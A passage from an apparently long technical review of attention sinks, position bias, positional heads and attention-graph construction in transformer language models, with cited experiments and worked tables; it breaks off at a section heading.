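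The explanation also implies that sinks should disappear if the weights don't have to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, judging by each token's share of the total weight. When they divided the sigmoid outputs by their sum, so that the weights again added up to 1, 30% of heads had one. In a model with 1 billion parameters, removing the constraint cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and made the model's predictions slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07).

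A third test leaves the softmax in place and gives the head another way to switch itself off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with gates, which multiply the output of attention by learned factors. A factor close to zero silences whatever it multiplies. The versions differ in how many factors there are and what determines them:

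| Gate | What sets the factor | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel | The token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head | The token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads | The token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per channel | Nothing (same for every token) | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
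| One per head | Nothing (same for every token) | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| One for all heads | Nothing (same for every token) | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position-based | The token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Word-based | The token's initial vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sun and colleagues write that gates per channel (a single entry of the output vector) and per head eliminate sinks "entirely". That overstates their own figures of 4.5% and 6.4%, but the drop is still very large. It occurs only if the gate responds to what the model has computed so far and can turn off one head without turning off the rest. This would be expected if sinks are a makeshift way of turning off a head, since different heads are useful in different contexts.

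The gated models still use a softmax, so the rule that weights sum to 1 isn't enough by itself to produce many sinks. It produces them when a head has no other way to add nothing.

The last column of the table shows the largest number in any token's internal vector. In most language models, a few entries of the first token's vector grow to thousands of times the usual size, and researchers long suspected that these massive activations and attention sinks were parts of one phenomenon. Sun and colleagues separated them by adding another normalisation to the output of each part of a layer, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left 44.7% of heads with a sink.

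### How the first token becomes the sink

A head that puts spare weight on the first token must have some way to recognise it. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this ability to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention passes on its value vector unchanged. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, which varies less than the individual vectors do. In Llama-2-7B, this difference activates a few unusually strong neurons in an early feed-forward network. These neurons write huge values into a few entries of the first token's vector, which cause queries in later layers to give that token large weights.

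Li and colleagues tested this account by creating sinks elsewhere. When they stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a new sink. It also became one when they amplified the difference between its attention output and the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not have this effect, so a larger output alone isn't enough. The account also fits another result from Gu and colleagues. In models where each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the oldest token in the window, which has already mixed in information from other tokens, doesn't usually become a sink.

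Li and colleagues also found fewer sinks with sigmoid attention, but they explain this differently. In their account, without the rule that weights sum to 1, later tokens no longer receive averages, so the first token stops being unusual. The sigmoid experiments therefore can't show whether sinks disappear because heads no longer need them or because the first token no longer stands out. The experiments with an extra key and with gates are better evidence that heads need sinks, since neither change removes the averaging.

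The most detailed trace of a sink comes from the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, start from the fact that this model adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query and key. Leaving out the scaling, the score is

$$s_{ij} = (x_i W_q + b_q)\cdot(x_j W_k + b_k)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is $b_q \cdot (x_j W_k)$. It doesn't contain $x_i$, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every token that attends to it. For the first token this term is exceptionally large, and Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the cause in three steps:

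1. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's initial vector.
2. The first feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three enormous entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
3. In later layers, the key matrices turn this signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

They then altered each part and measured the average weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11. The inputs were 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens.

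| Change | Average weight on position 1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Blank out the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three entries | 0.367 |
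| Zero three random parts of the key matrices | 0.563 |

The sink depends on position and hardly at all on the token. Swapping position signals affects the sink only after the first feed-forward network has processed them, which supports the second step. The explanation is still incomplete, because removing the query biases leaves almost half the weight in place.

The GPT-2 circuit can't explain sinks in general, because many models without query biases also have them. Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model without any position encoding, and Sun and colleagues found them in 73.9% of the heads of a model with extra attention layers in place of feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary, and that models learn to form sinks with whatever components they have. A fix that disables one circuit may therefore fail in another model,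 or the model may learn to form sinks through a different circuit during training. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo proves that softmax transformers need sinks for certain tasks.

### Secondary sinks

Periods and line breaks later in the text often become sinks too, in the same early layers as the first token. Sun and colleagues explain that these tokens attend mostly to themselves early on, so the model processes them almost as if nothing came before them.

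In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found another kind of sink, which forms in later layers. They ran DeepSeek-14B on competition mathematics problems and looked for tokens whose internal vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's. In one run, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved like any others up to layer 22. That layer's feed-forward network then turned their vectors toward the first token's direction and made them far longer, and the tokens began to attract attention weight.

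Secondary sinks usually form on tokens that carry little meaning, but most such tokens never become sinks. Wong and colleagues found that the two groups already form separate clusters by layer 19, so earlier layers evidently determine which tokens become sinks. A secondary sink lasts for between 2 and 22 layers. When the feed-forward network writes a longer vector, the sink receives more weight and lasts for more layers.

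Secondary sinks receive less weight than the first token. They appear in the middle layers, where the first token's sink score is lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks compensate for this decline, but no experiment has yet shown a causal link. Among the 11 model families in the study, the Qwen families have secondary sinks, but Llama-3.1, Phi-4 and CodeLlama do not. These sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more common after training on large amounts of mathematics. Their effect on a model's answers is unknown. Deleting the first column of a Qwen model's attention map to remove sinks will therefore miss some, which can be thousands of tokens into the text.

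### What sinks do

Researchers agree much more about how sinks arise than about what they do. The simplest view is that a sink passively absorbs spare attention weight and adds little to the output because its value vector is short. The models with an extra key are good evidence that a passive sink can be enough, since that key's value vector was exactly zero and the models worked as well as any others.

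Ran-Milo and colleagues credit Barbero and colleagues (2025) with another view, that sinks guard against over-mixing. Each attention layer adds a mixture of other tokens' vectors to every token. After dozens of layers, the vectors could become too alike to distinguish one token from another. Weight on a sink makes the mixture smaller, which slows this down. This view is compatible with a passive store because it explains why storing weight would be useful.

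Sun and colleagues propose a related explanation, that sinks help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction. When they trained on the same kind of text but counted only the predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 5.8%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 10.0. This result supports their view. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks guard against over-mixing, since a model that always has thousands of tokens to mix should need such a guard at least as much.

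Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks play an active role. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the value vectors of later tokens tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.2, so when a head gives many irrelevant tokens a small weight, their contributions add up. The first token's value vector points the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2 to the rest, and on their view it cancels this sum.

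When a sink's value vector opposes the others, they cancel, and the head's output is shortest at some sink weight below 100%. A sink that was only a passive store, with a short value vector, would shorten the output steadily as its weight approached 100%. The worked example with value vectors $(-0.1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ shows the effect of cancellation when the first token's weight changes and the other two keep their ratio of 2 to 1. The output has a length of 0.54 when the first token has 70% of the weight, 0.016 at about 95%, and 0.10 at 100%. Cunningham and Cirone observed the same dip in real heads.

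They also shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 while leaving the attention weights alone. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector became shorter, which shows that the model relies on the vector even though it is short. This is a cleaner test than dropping the token from memory, because the other weights don't grow. It doesn't show that the model uses the vector for cancellation, because shrinking the vector also shrinks the part at right angles to the other value vectors, which later layers could be using as a constant. Models with a zero vector also perform well, so not every model needs a sink that opposes other tokens. The experiment shows at most that a model trained with an ordinary sink comes to depend on what the sink adds.

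The remaining views treat heavily weighted tokens as carriers of information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes a three-step mechanism, "catch, tag, release". A sink catches the attention of a group of later tokens. Each of them receives the sink's value vector as a shared tag, which stays in the residual stream for deeper layers. In one head in layer 3, two sinks attracted the later tokens, and the head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to. Such clusters show that the information is available, but showing that later layers use it requires intervening on the tag. The paper presents its mechanism as an addition to earlier accounts, meant for sinks that appear later in a text and depend on the text's content.

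*Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines "attention attractors", tokens that receive very large weights across many layers. Most are words with little meaning of their own, such as "the". The paper reports that these tokens gather information from the preceding text, which the model then uses for later predictions. A large weight on "the" could therefore reflect reliance on the text before it. The earlier experiment with OPT-1.3B was based on a similar idea, that function words relay context.

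These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so it can serve as a store, a constant or a tag, but not as a summary of other text. The word "the" in the middle of a paragraph can serve as a summary, because by the middle layers, attention may have copied information from earlier text into its position many times.

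Su and colleagues hold that a sink must not only get a large weight but also contribute little relative to that weight. By that standard, an attractor that passes on useful context isn't a sink. The sink score doesn't distinguish the two because it measures only weight. Calling a token a sink because of its score alone, and then concluding that it carries no information, is therefore circular.

### Having no meaning and having no effect

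In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-13B, replacing the first four tokens with line breaks made little difference, whereas removing them ruined the predictions. The model relied on having tokens at those positions, but hardly on which tokens they were. So if a prompt begins with "Yesterday" and that word gets 70% of the weight in most heads, the weight is not evidence that the answer depends on the word. Neither is a collapse in the predictions when someone deletes the word's keys and values. Replacing the word with another is a much better test.

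A meaningful first word can still affect the answer. Sun and colleagues found that over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary develop massive activations when placed first, and that normalisation then makes their vectors almost identical. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the second layer. A first word therefore probably influences the answer mainly through the earliest layers, before its position becomes a sink, and the large weights in later layers do not measure that influence. Many models avoid this problem by placing a special marker before the text.

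Leaving sinks out of an attention map is reasonable if the question is which words supplied content, but rescaling the remaining weights can mislead. Suppose the first of three tokens is a sink, and the weights are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 in one head and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in another. After the sink is removed and the weights are rescaled, both heads show 0.75 and 0.25. This hides the fact that the first head was almost inactive, while the same two tokens had 40 times as much weight in the second.

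## Links that follow position rather than meaning

Some tokens receive large attention weights because of their position in a text, regardless of their meaning. Attention sinks are the best-known example, but even an untrained model gives some positions more attention than others.

In an untrained model, queries and keys are random vectors. Their dot products are close to zero and barely differ between tokens, so the softmax gives all visible tokens nearly the same weight. Token $i$ can attend to $i$ tokens, including itself, which makes every weight in row $i$ about $1/i$. In a text of $n$ tokens, token $k$ then receives a total of

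$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

For a text of 100 tokens, this gives:

| Token | Total weight received | Average over the tokens that can attend to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.19 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 4.19 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Ranking the tokens by attention received therefore reproduces the order of the text. Averaging, as the sink score does, narrows the gap between early and late tokens but doesn't change the ranking. So high attention to the opening words of a text in a trained model is informative only if it exceeds what their position alone would produce.

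### How depth strengthens the bias

Stacking layers increases the first token's influence. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and there is no residual stream. In the first layer, the last of 100 tokens takes 1% of its vector from token 1. In the second layer, it averages 100 vectors that all contain some of token 1, so the share rises to 5.2%. After three layers the share is 14.3%, while the last token's share of its own vector has fallen to one millionth.

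Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, in a model with only attention layers, the first token's share of every position approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. As in the rollout example, each layer moves a little more of the first token into every later position, because softmax gives every visible token some weight.

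Many models also favour nearby tokens by design, which works against this. One such design, ALiBi, lowers each score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. In a single layer, the weight then falls steadily with distance. Over $L$ layers, Wu and colleagues show that a token $x$ positions back has an influence proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{x+L-1}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

The binomial is Jin and colleagues' count of the paths between two positions. The product is largest at a distance of about $(L-1)/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.1$, that is roughly 105 tokens back in a 12-layer model and 219 in a 24-layer one. A preference for nearby tokens in every layer can therefore still add up to a preference for distant ones.

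Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find an item in a list of eight and give its label. They then tested the networks with the same item at two positions, only one of which had the correct label, and compared accuracy when the correct position was the earlier or the later one. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly, although the answers in the training data were spread evenly over all positions.

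### Position bias before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds the residual stream to the uniform model by replacing each layer's attention map $M$, whose weights are all $1/i$, with

$$N = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha M$$

where $\alpha$ is the share that comes from attention. Multiplying these matrices gives a lopsided U. Influence on the final position is greatest for the earliest tokens, declines through the text, and jumps up again at the last token, whose information can reach the output without moving.

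Chowdhury compared this prediction with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048 tokens, measuring influence by the gradient of the output with respect to each token's input vector. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Rank correlation compares only how the positions are ordered by influence, but the distance between the two profiles was small too, at 0.02.

Qwen2 uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. Many researchers blame RoPE for models' neglect of the middle of long texts. Chowdhury argues that RoPE can't contribute to this before training, because rotating a random vector with no preferred direction doesn't change its distribution, so the scores have the same distribution at every distance.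 Removing RoPE from the untrained model hardly changed the profile (a rank correlation of 0.99 again). The argument doesn't extend to trained models, whose queries and keys are no longer random.

Chowdhury makes the stronger claim that ordinary training doesn't overcome this bias. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the profile was still U-shaped, and the ratio of highest to lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. But a similar shape doesn't prove a common cause. Recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one, so training alone could produce a preference for them. The training data also matter, since Wu and colleagues' small networks did worse on answers in the middle only after training on data that put the answers at the two ends.

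In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out that the uniform model predicts a falling influence curve with a spike at one token, whereas trained models often have a broad U. They measure how much each layer of a trained model takes from attention and how much from the residual stream, and use these shares in rollout. Across 30 combinations of models and texts, the average distance between the calculated and measured influence profiles was 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that the two profiles put all their influence at opposite ends of the text. The distance was 0.60 with Abnar and Zuidema's equal split and 0.62 without a residual stream.

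For the five models that use ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the text from the calculation by setting every query-key product to zero. Only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured shares remained, yet the distances on educational web pages were just 0.02 to 0.15. This shows that an average over many texts can look like a finding about how a model reads when it mostly describes position. Because the profiles are averages over 1,000 texts, they don't show that content has little influence in any one text.

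### The fall of attention with distance

Trained models put more weight on nearby tokens than uniform attention would. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* measures this over short distances in Wikipedia text, averaging the weights over all heads and layers:

| Model | 5 tokens back | 20 back | 50 back | 95 back | Fall from 5 to 95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
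| GPT-2 | 0.0184 | 0.0045 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 | 91% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.0110 | 0.0037 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 87% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.0113 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 81% |

Most of the decline occurs within the first 50 tokens. In LLaMA, however, the average weight at exactly 100 tokens back was 3.7 times the average at 5 tokens back. The paper excludes this measurement and attributes the jump to the attention sink, because some of the tokens at that distance were the first in the text.

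According to the paper, part of the decline is arithmetic. Only tokens with at least 95 others before them can attend 95 tokens back, and these tokens spread their weight over more tokens than earlier ones do. If every token in a 512-token text attended uniformly, the average weight would fall by 55% between distances of 5 and 95, but the measured declines are considerably steeper.

A model may still use distant tokens even if their average attention weight is low. In another test, a prompt stated facts about four invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. When the relevant fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84% and LLaMA-3.2-1B's from 35.5% to 58.5%. The spacing between the facts also changed, which may explain the rise. The paper also cites OPT's lead over LLaMA as evidence that the decline in attention with distance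 doesn't predict retrieval. This seems mistaken, since OPT has the gentler decline and should do better if the decline matters.

### Heads that attend a fixed distance back

Averages over heads hide a more striking pattern. Some heads give most of their weight to the token a fixed number of positions back, which appears in the attention map as a diagonal line. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, identify such heads by their average weight at an offset $\Delta$:

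$$\frac{1}{n-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{n} \alpha_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, left out the first four positions because of attention sinks, and set the threshold at 0.1. Uniform attention would score about 0.001. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all have heads above the threshold at offsets from 0 to 4.

When Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their score, and many scored higher than before. The diagonals therefore depend very little on the text's content.

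Their explanation starts with the queries and keys before RoPE rotates them. In these heads, the queries or the keys (often both) point in nearly the same direction for every token, so the words hardly affect the score. What remains is a sum of waves that depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

Each pair of entries rotates at its own speed $\theta_\ell$ and adds one wave to the score. The waves' strengths $A_\ell$ and shifts $\varphi_\ell$ are almost the same for all tokens, so many waves peak together at about the same distance for every token. The score is high at that distance, which produces a diagonal. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving a few pairs unrotated. The diagonals weakened most when those pairs normally rotate fast and least when they normally rotate slowly.

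In an untrained model, RoPE does not increase attention to tokens at any particular distance. The rotation can produce a diagonal pattern only after training has made the queries and keys alike, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in calling the pattern intrinsic to the architecture.

### Positional heads can still matter

It is tempting to dismiss a diagonal as meaningless, since it would be there for any text. Induction, the copying of a repeated pattern, shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a text contains "Anna Berg" and later "Anna" again, and the model predicts "Berg". Elhage and colleagues described how two heads can do this together:

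1. At "Berg", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the information that the preceding word was "Anna".
2. At the second "Anna", another head searches for a position that follows an "Anna", finds "Berg" and copies it.

The previous-token head's attention pattern is a diagonal at offset 1. The head links "Berg" to "Anna" only because they are neighbours, as it would any other two neighbouring tokens. Yet the second head could not find "Berg" without this link. Cheng and colleagues prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this arrangement in training, with a diagonal head in its first layer.

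*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proves that some tasks require positional heads. The paper calls a head positional on an input if rearranging the earlier tokens' vectors leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolic if each score moves with its vector. A single symbolic head can't return the symbol at a requested place in a list, and a simple positional head can't look up the value attached to a given symbol. Finding the value attached to the *last* occurrence of a repeated symbol requires a head that is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic.

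"Positional" describes how a head selects a token, and the model may still need the information the head copies from that token. The link from "Berg" to "Anna" is poor evidence that the model recognised a name, but the model may well rely on that link.

### Three controls for position

Showing that attention links follow meaning requires ruling out position as the explanation. The easiest control is to run an untrained model, with the same architecture but random parameters, on the same texts. Any pattern that also appears there does not come from training. For a single attention weight, multiplying $\alpha_{ij}$ by $i$ gives a similar comparison, since a result of 1 means that the weight is what uniform attention would give. But the untrained model has no diagonals or attention sinks, which arise in training, so a pattern that is much stronger in the trained model may still be purely positional.

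Matching pairs of words by distance deals with that problem. To test whether a head links pronouns to the people they refer to, researchers should compare those pairs with unrelated words the same number of tokens apart. Otherwise, GPT-2's average weight would differ almost tenfold between related words 5 tokens apart and unrelated words 50 tokens apart, even if meaning played no part. The pairs should also have similar positions in the text, as the jump at 100 tokens shows. Wu and colleagues did the reverse when they tested identical items at swapped positions, holding content fixed to isolate the effect of position.

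The third control is to shuffle the order of the text and see whether the weights stay with the positions or follow the words. Urrutia and colleagues measure this with two scores. The positional score is the cosine between the new weights and the weights expected if they stayed in place. The symbolic score uses the weights expected if they followed the words. Suppose two blocks of text have average weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and a researcher swaps their contents. If the weights at the two places remain (0.08, 0.02), the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.47. If they become (0.02, 0.08), the two scores are reversed.

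If both blocks have a weight of 0.05 before and after the swap, both scores are 1, although the head's attention depends on neither place nor word. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be close to both positional and symbolic behaviour only if its attention is nearly uniform. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses the same scores but gives more influence to swaps that move more weight. In Gemma-2-2B, on a prompt listing people and their favourite colours, heads in early layers were mostly positional and those in late layers more symbolic.

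Averaging can make a shuffled-order test look more decisive than it is. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* moved a ten-word window along eight texts, so that every word passed through every position, and measured each position's importance with a gradient-based method. The resulting profiles of importance by position had a correlation above 0.99 between ordinary and scrambled text in all four models. But each profile averages over all the words, which largely cancels the differences between individual words, so two texts can have the same profile even if the model relies on quite different words in each.

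Scrambling the words also gives the model unfamiliar input and changes the information each position receives from its neighbours. If an attention weight in a later layer moves, the cause may be that information rather than the original word. Rearranging the vectors that enter a single layer avoids this problem, but tests only that layer's heads.

Because a previous-token head selects by position, it would give related words no more weight than unrelated neighbours, and its links would stay in the same positions when the words moved. Both results would describe the head correctly, but they would not show whether the model relies on it. Testing that requires ablating the head on a text with a repeated pattern to copy.

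## How token graphs are built from the largest weights

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the attention map of a single head contains about 500,000 weights, and even a small model has hundreds of heads. To find structure in these weights, researchers often keep only the largest ones and draw an attention graph, in which the nodes are tokens and each remaining weight is an edge between two of them. Sinks and positional heads produce some of the largest weights in any text, so they supply many of the edges unless researchers filter those edges out.

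Token graphs can also come from other sources. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) links tokens by tracing how learned features inside the model affect its output, which takes half an hour to three hours per example on one GPU. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) uses a version of information flow routes that ranks links by the size of the vectors they carry. Attention graphs are simpler because they require little more than the weights.

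### The steps of the construction

Most constructions follow the same steps:

1. Choose the layers and heads.
2. Average the maps of different heads, or keep each head's links apart.
3. Decide whether to drop self-links (a token's attention to itself) and links to sinks.
4. Give each remaining pair of tokens a score, which is usually the weight itself.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest scores.
6. Keep or discard the direction of each link.

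Three rules are common for step 5. The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest scores $s_{ij}$ in each row, where $s_{ij}$ is the score of the link from token $i$ to token $j$. A threshold keeps every pair with $s_{ij} \ge \tau$. A percentile cut keeps a fixed share of all the scores in a map, such as the largest 10%.

Each step can change the graph a great deal, even though the model and the text stay the same.

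### Dropping sinks and self-links

Suppose token 4 gives weights of 0.70, 0.12 and 0.10 to the three tokens before it and 0.08 to itself, and the first token is a sink. These are its weights before and after the removals, rescaled to sum to 1:

| | Token 1 (sink) | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (itself) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Without the sink | – | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
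| Without the sink and the self-link | – | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |

With $k = 1$, only the link to the sink is kept. If most rows look like this one, the graph is a star centred on the first token, regardless of the text. Once the sink is removed, token 2 has the strongest link, but only by a small margin. The graph then contains one link to token 2 and doesn't show that token 3 had nearly as much weight or that the head put 70% of its weight elsewhere.

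The order of tokens 2 and 3 could also easily reverse. If token 3's value vector is more than 20% longer than token 2's, token 3 has the longer weighted vector. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that differences of that size are not unusual in BERT.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the remaining weights, so it has no effect on the top-k rule, but it can change which weights pass a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 keeps only the sink in the original row, but it keeps tokens 2 and 3 in the rescaled one.

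*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which examines attention in models that process images and text, calls it common practice to set the weight on the start-of-text marker to zero. This leaves any secondary sinks in place. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) remove self-links from the graph but store their weights as properties of the tokens, which loses less information than setting them to zero. One could store the weight on a sink the same way to preserve the information that a head was nearly inactive.

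### Averaging heads or keeping them apart

Averaging the maps of one layer into a single map makes the graph much smaller, but it can hide a specialised head. If one of 24 heads puts a weight of 0.9 on a token and the other 23 each put 0.01 on it, the average is 0.047. A token that gets 0.05 from every head therefore ranks higher.

Keeping heads apart avoids this, but a large weight in one head is weak evidence that the head matters. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tested this in a model with 448 heads, using special marker tokens that each have a name and a description. The attention weight from markers to their own names, averaged over heads in four neighbouring layers, predicted the effect of blocking those links fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of layers). For single heads, the weight was almost uncorrelated with the effect of ablating the head (0.01). The two tests are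 not quite comparable, because one blocks links and the other ablates whole heads, and backup heads may compensate for the loss. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every heavy link in every head as important.

Frasca and colleagues draw a single link between two tokens and attach a list of the weights from all layers and heads, which keeps the heads separate. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, the list has 1,024 entries.

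### Choosing which links to keep

A percentile cut over a whole map favours links from early tokens, which divide their attention among fewer candidates and so tend to give larger weights. Under uniform attention, where every weight in row $i$ is $1/i$, the map of a 100-token text has 5,050 permitted entries. The largest 10% are the 505 entries that make up the first 31 rows and nine entries of row 32, so the last 68 tokens keep no links. If the percentile also counts the zeros above the diagonal, the cut keeps 1,000 links, all from the first 45 tokens.

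Real attention is far from uniform, and a late token with one very large weight still stays in the graph. But a late token that spreads its attention over many relevant words may drop out, while an early token keeps most of its links because it has few tokens to attend to.

The top-k rule corrects this for the tokens that attend, because each keeps $k$ links (or all its links, if it has fewer), but not for the tokens that receive attention. Suppose $k = 5$ and chance alone decides which weights in each row are largest. In a 100-token text, the first token then receives about 20 links on average, the fiftieth about 3.5 and the last 0.05. Early tokens can therefore look like hubs under either rule even if the model has no preference for them. The top-k rule also forces every token to keep links, even if its weights are nearly equal.

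A fixed threshold doesn't force weak links into the graph, and it limits their number. Since a row sums to 1, at most 19 of its weights can exceed 0.05. However, Frasca and colleagues keep a link if its weight exceeds the threshold in any head of any layer, so a token can have many more than 19 links. They varied the threshold on question-answering texts from LLaMA-2-7B and trained a detector of false statements on each set of graphs:

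| Threshold | Average number of links | Share of possible links | Detection score (maximum 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 0.7% | 38.4 |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 4.8% | 41.0 |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 9.4% | 40.3 |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 35.5% | 40.3 |
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 97.4% | 40.1 |

The detector works about equally well with 5% of the links as with 97%. Smaller graphs are therefore the practical choice for building a detector, since the smallest need about 23 MB of memory and the largest about 1,177 MB. But because performance barely changes, the detector's success can't show someone interpreting the links which threshold separates real relations from noise.

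*LEMON* (2026) shrinks the graph further by merging tokens into larger nodes. It first drops weak links and all links between prompt tokens, then merges the whole prompt into one node and neighbouring response tokens into windows. The graph still shows how strongly a passage of the response attended to the prompt, but not which words in the prompt received the weight.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) computes its measures from all $N(N-1)/2$ links between $N$ tokens, and uses a threshold only to decide which links to draw in its figures. This avoids choosing an arbitrary cutoff for the measures, but they still include any effects of attention sinks and token position.

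### Sweeping the threshold

Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, recognised that a graph built with one threshold is unstable. They wanted to distinguish human writing from text generated by GPT-2 and a similar model, using the attention maps of BERT. Instead of choosing a threshold, they raised it in steps and counted the links, components and loops at each one. A component is a group of tokens connected by links, directly or through other tokens. Ignoring direction, the number of independent loops is

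$$\text{loops} = \text{links} - \text{tokens} + \text{components}$$

For one BERT head and the sentence "I love you", which has five tokens including the markers at its ends, the graph changes as follows:

| Threshold | Links | Components | Loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Higher | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Above every weight | 0 | 5 | 0 |

This approach comes from topological data analysis, which looks for features of a shape that persist as the scale changes. Each component or loop exists over some range of thresholds, and a long range suggests that the feature is more than noise.

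The three-token map from the first section gives an example of such a record. Its links have weights of 0.8 (from token 2 to token 1), 0.7 (from 3 to 1) and 0.2 (from 3 to 2). As the threshold falls from 1, the first link joins tokens 1 and 2 at 0.8, the second adds token 3 at 0.7, and the third closes a loop at 0.2. In general, the components of an $n$-token text depend only on the $n - 1$ links that connect all the tokens with the largest possible total weight. These links form the maximum spanning tree. In this example, both links in the tree lead to token 1.

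If a head has a strong sink, its tree is a star around that sink. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) shows an example from BERT with the ungrammatical sentence "There is snowing today." One head attends mostly to the next token, so its tree is a chain. Another attends mostly to the separator that marks the end of the text, so its tree is a star, and neither shape shows anything about what the words mean.

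Small departures from these shapes can still be informative. On texts from the smallest GPT-2, a simple classifier using all of Kushnareva and colleagues' features identified the source with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for a fully trained BERT. In at least some heads, the weights for human texts were more concentrated on the spanning tree. Kushnareva and colleagues also found that the features contained information about sentence length and grammatical depth, but very little about meaning. This is unsurprising because the features count components and loops without recording which words belong to them.

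*The Topological BERT* (Perez and Reinauer, 2022) tested how many heads such a classifier needs. In recognising grammatical sentences, its accuracy was 81.2% with all 144 of BERT's heads and 81.0% with the best ten. Most of the selected heads attended mainly to the separator. A graph can be useful for classification even when most of its heavy links lead to a sink, so good accuracy doesn't show that the links represent relations between words.

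### Discarding direction

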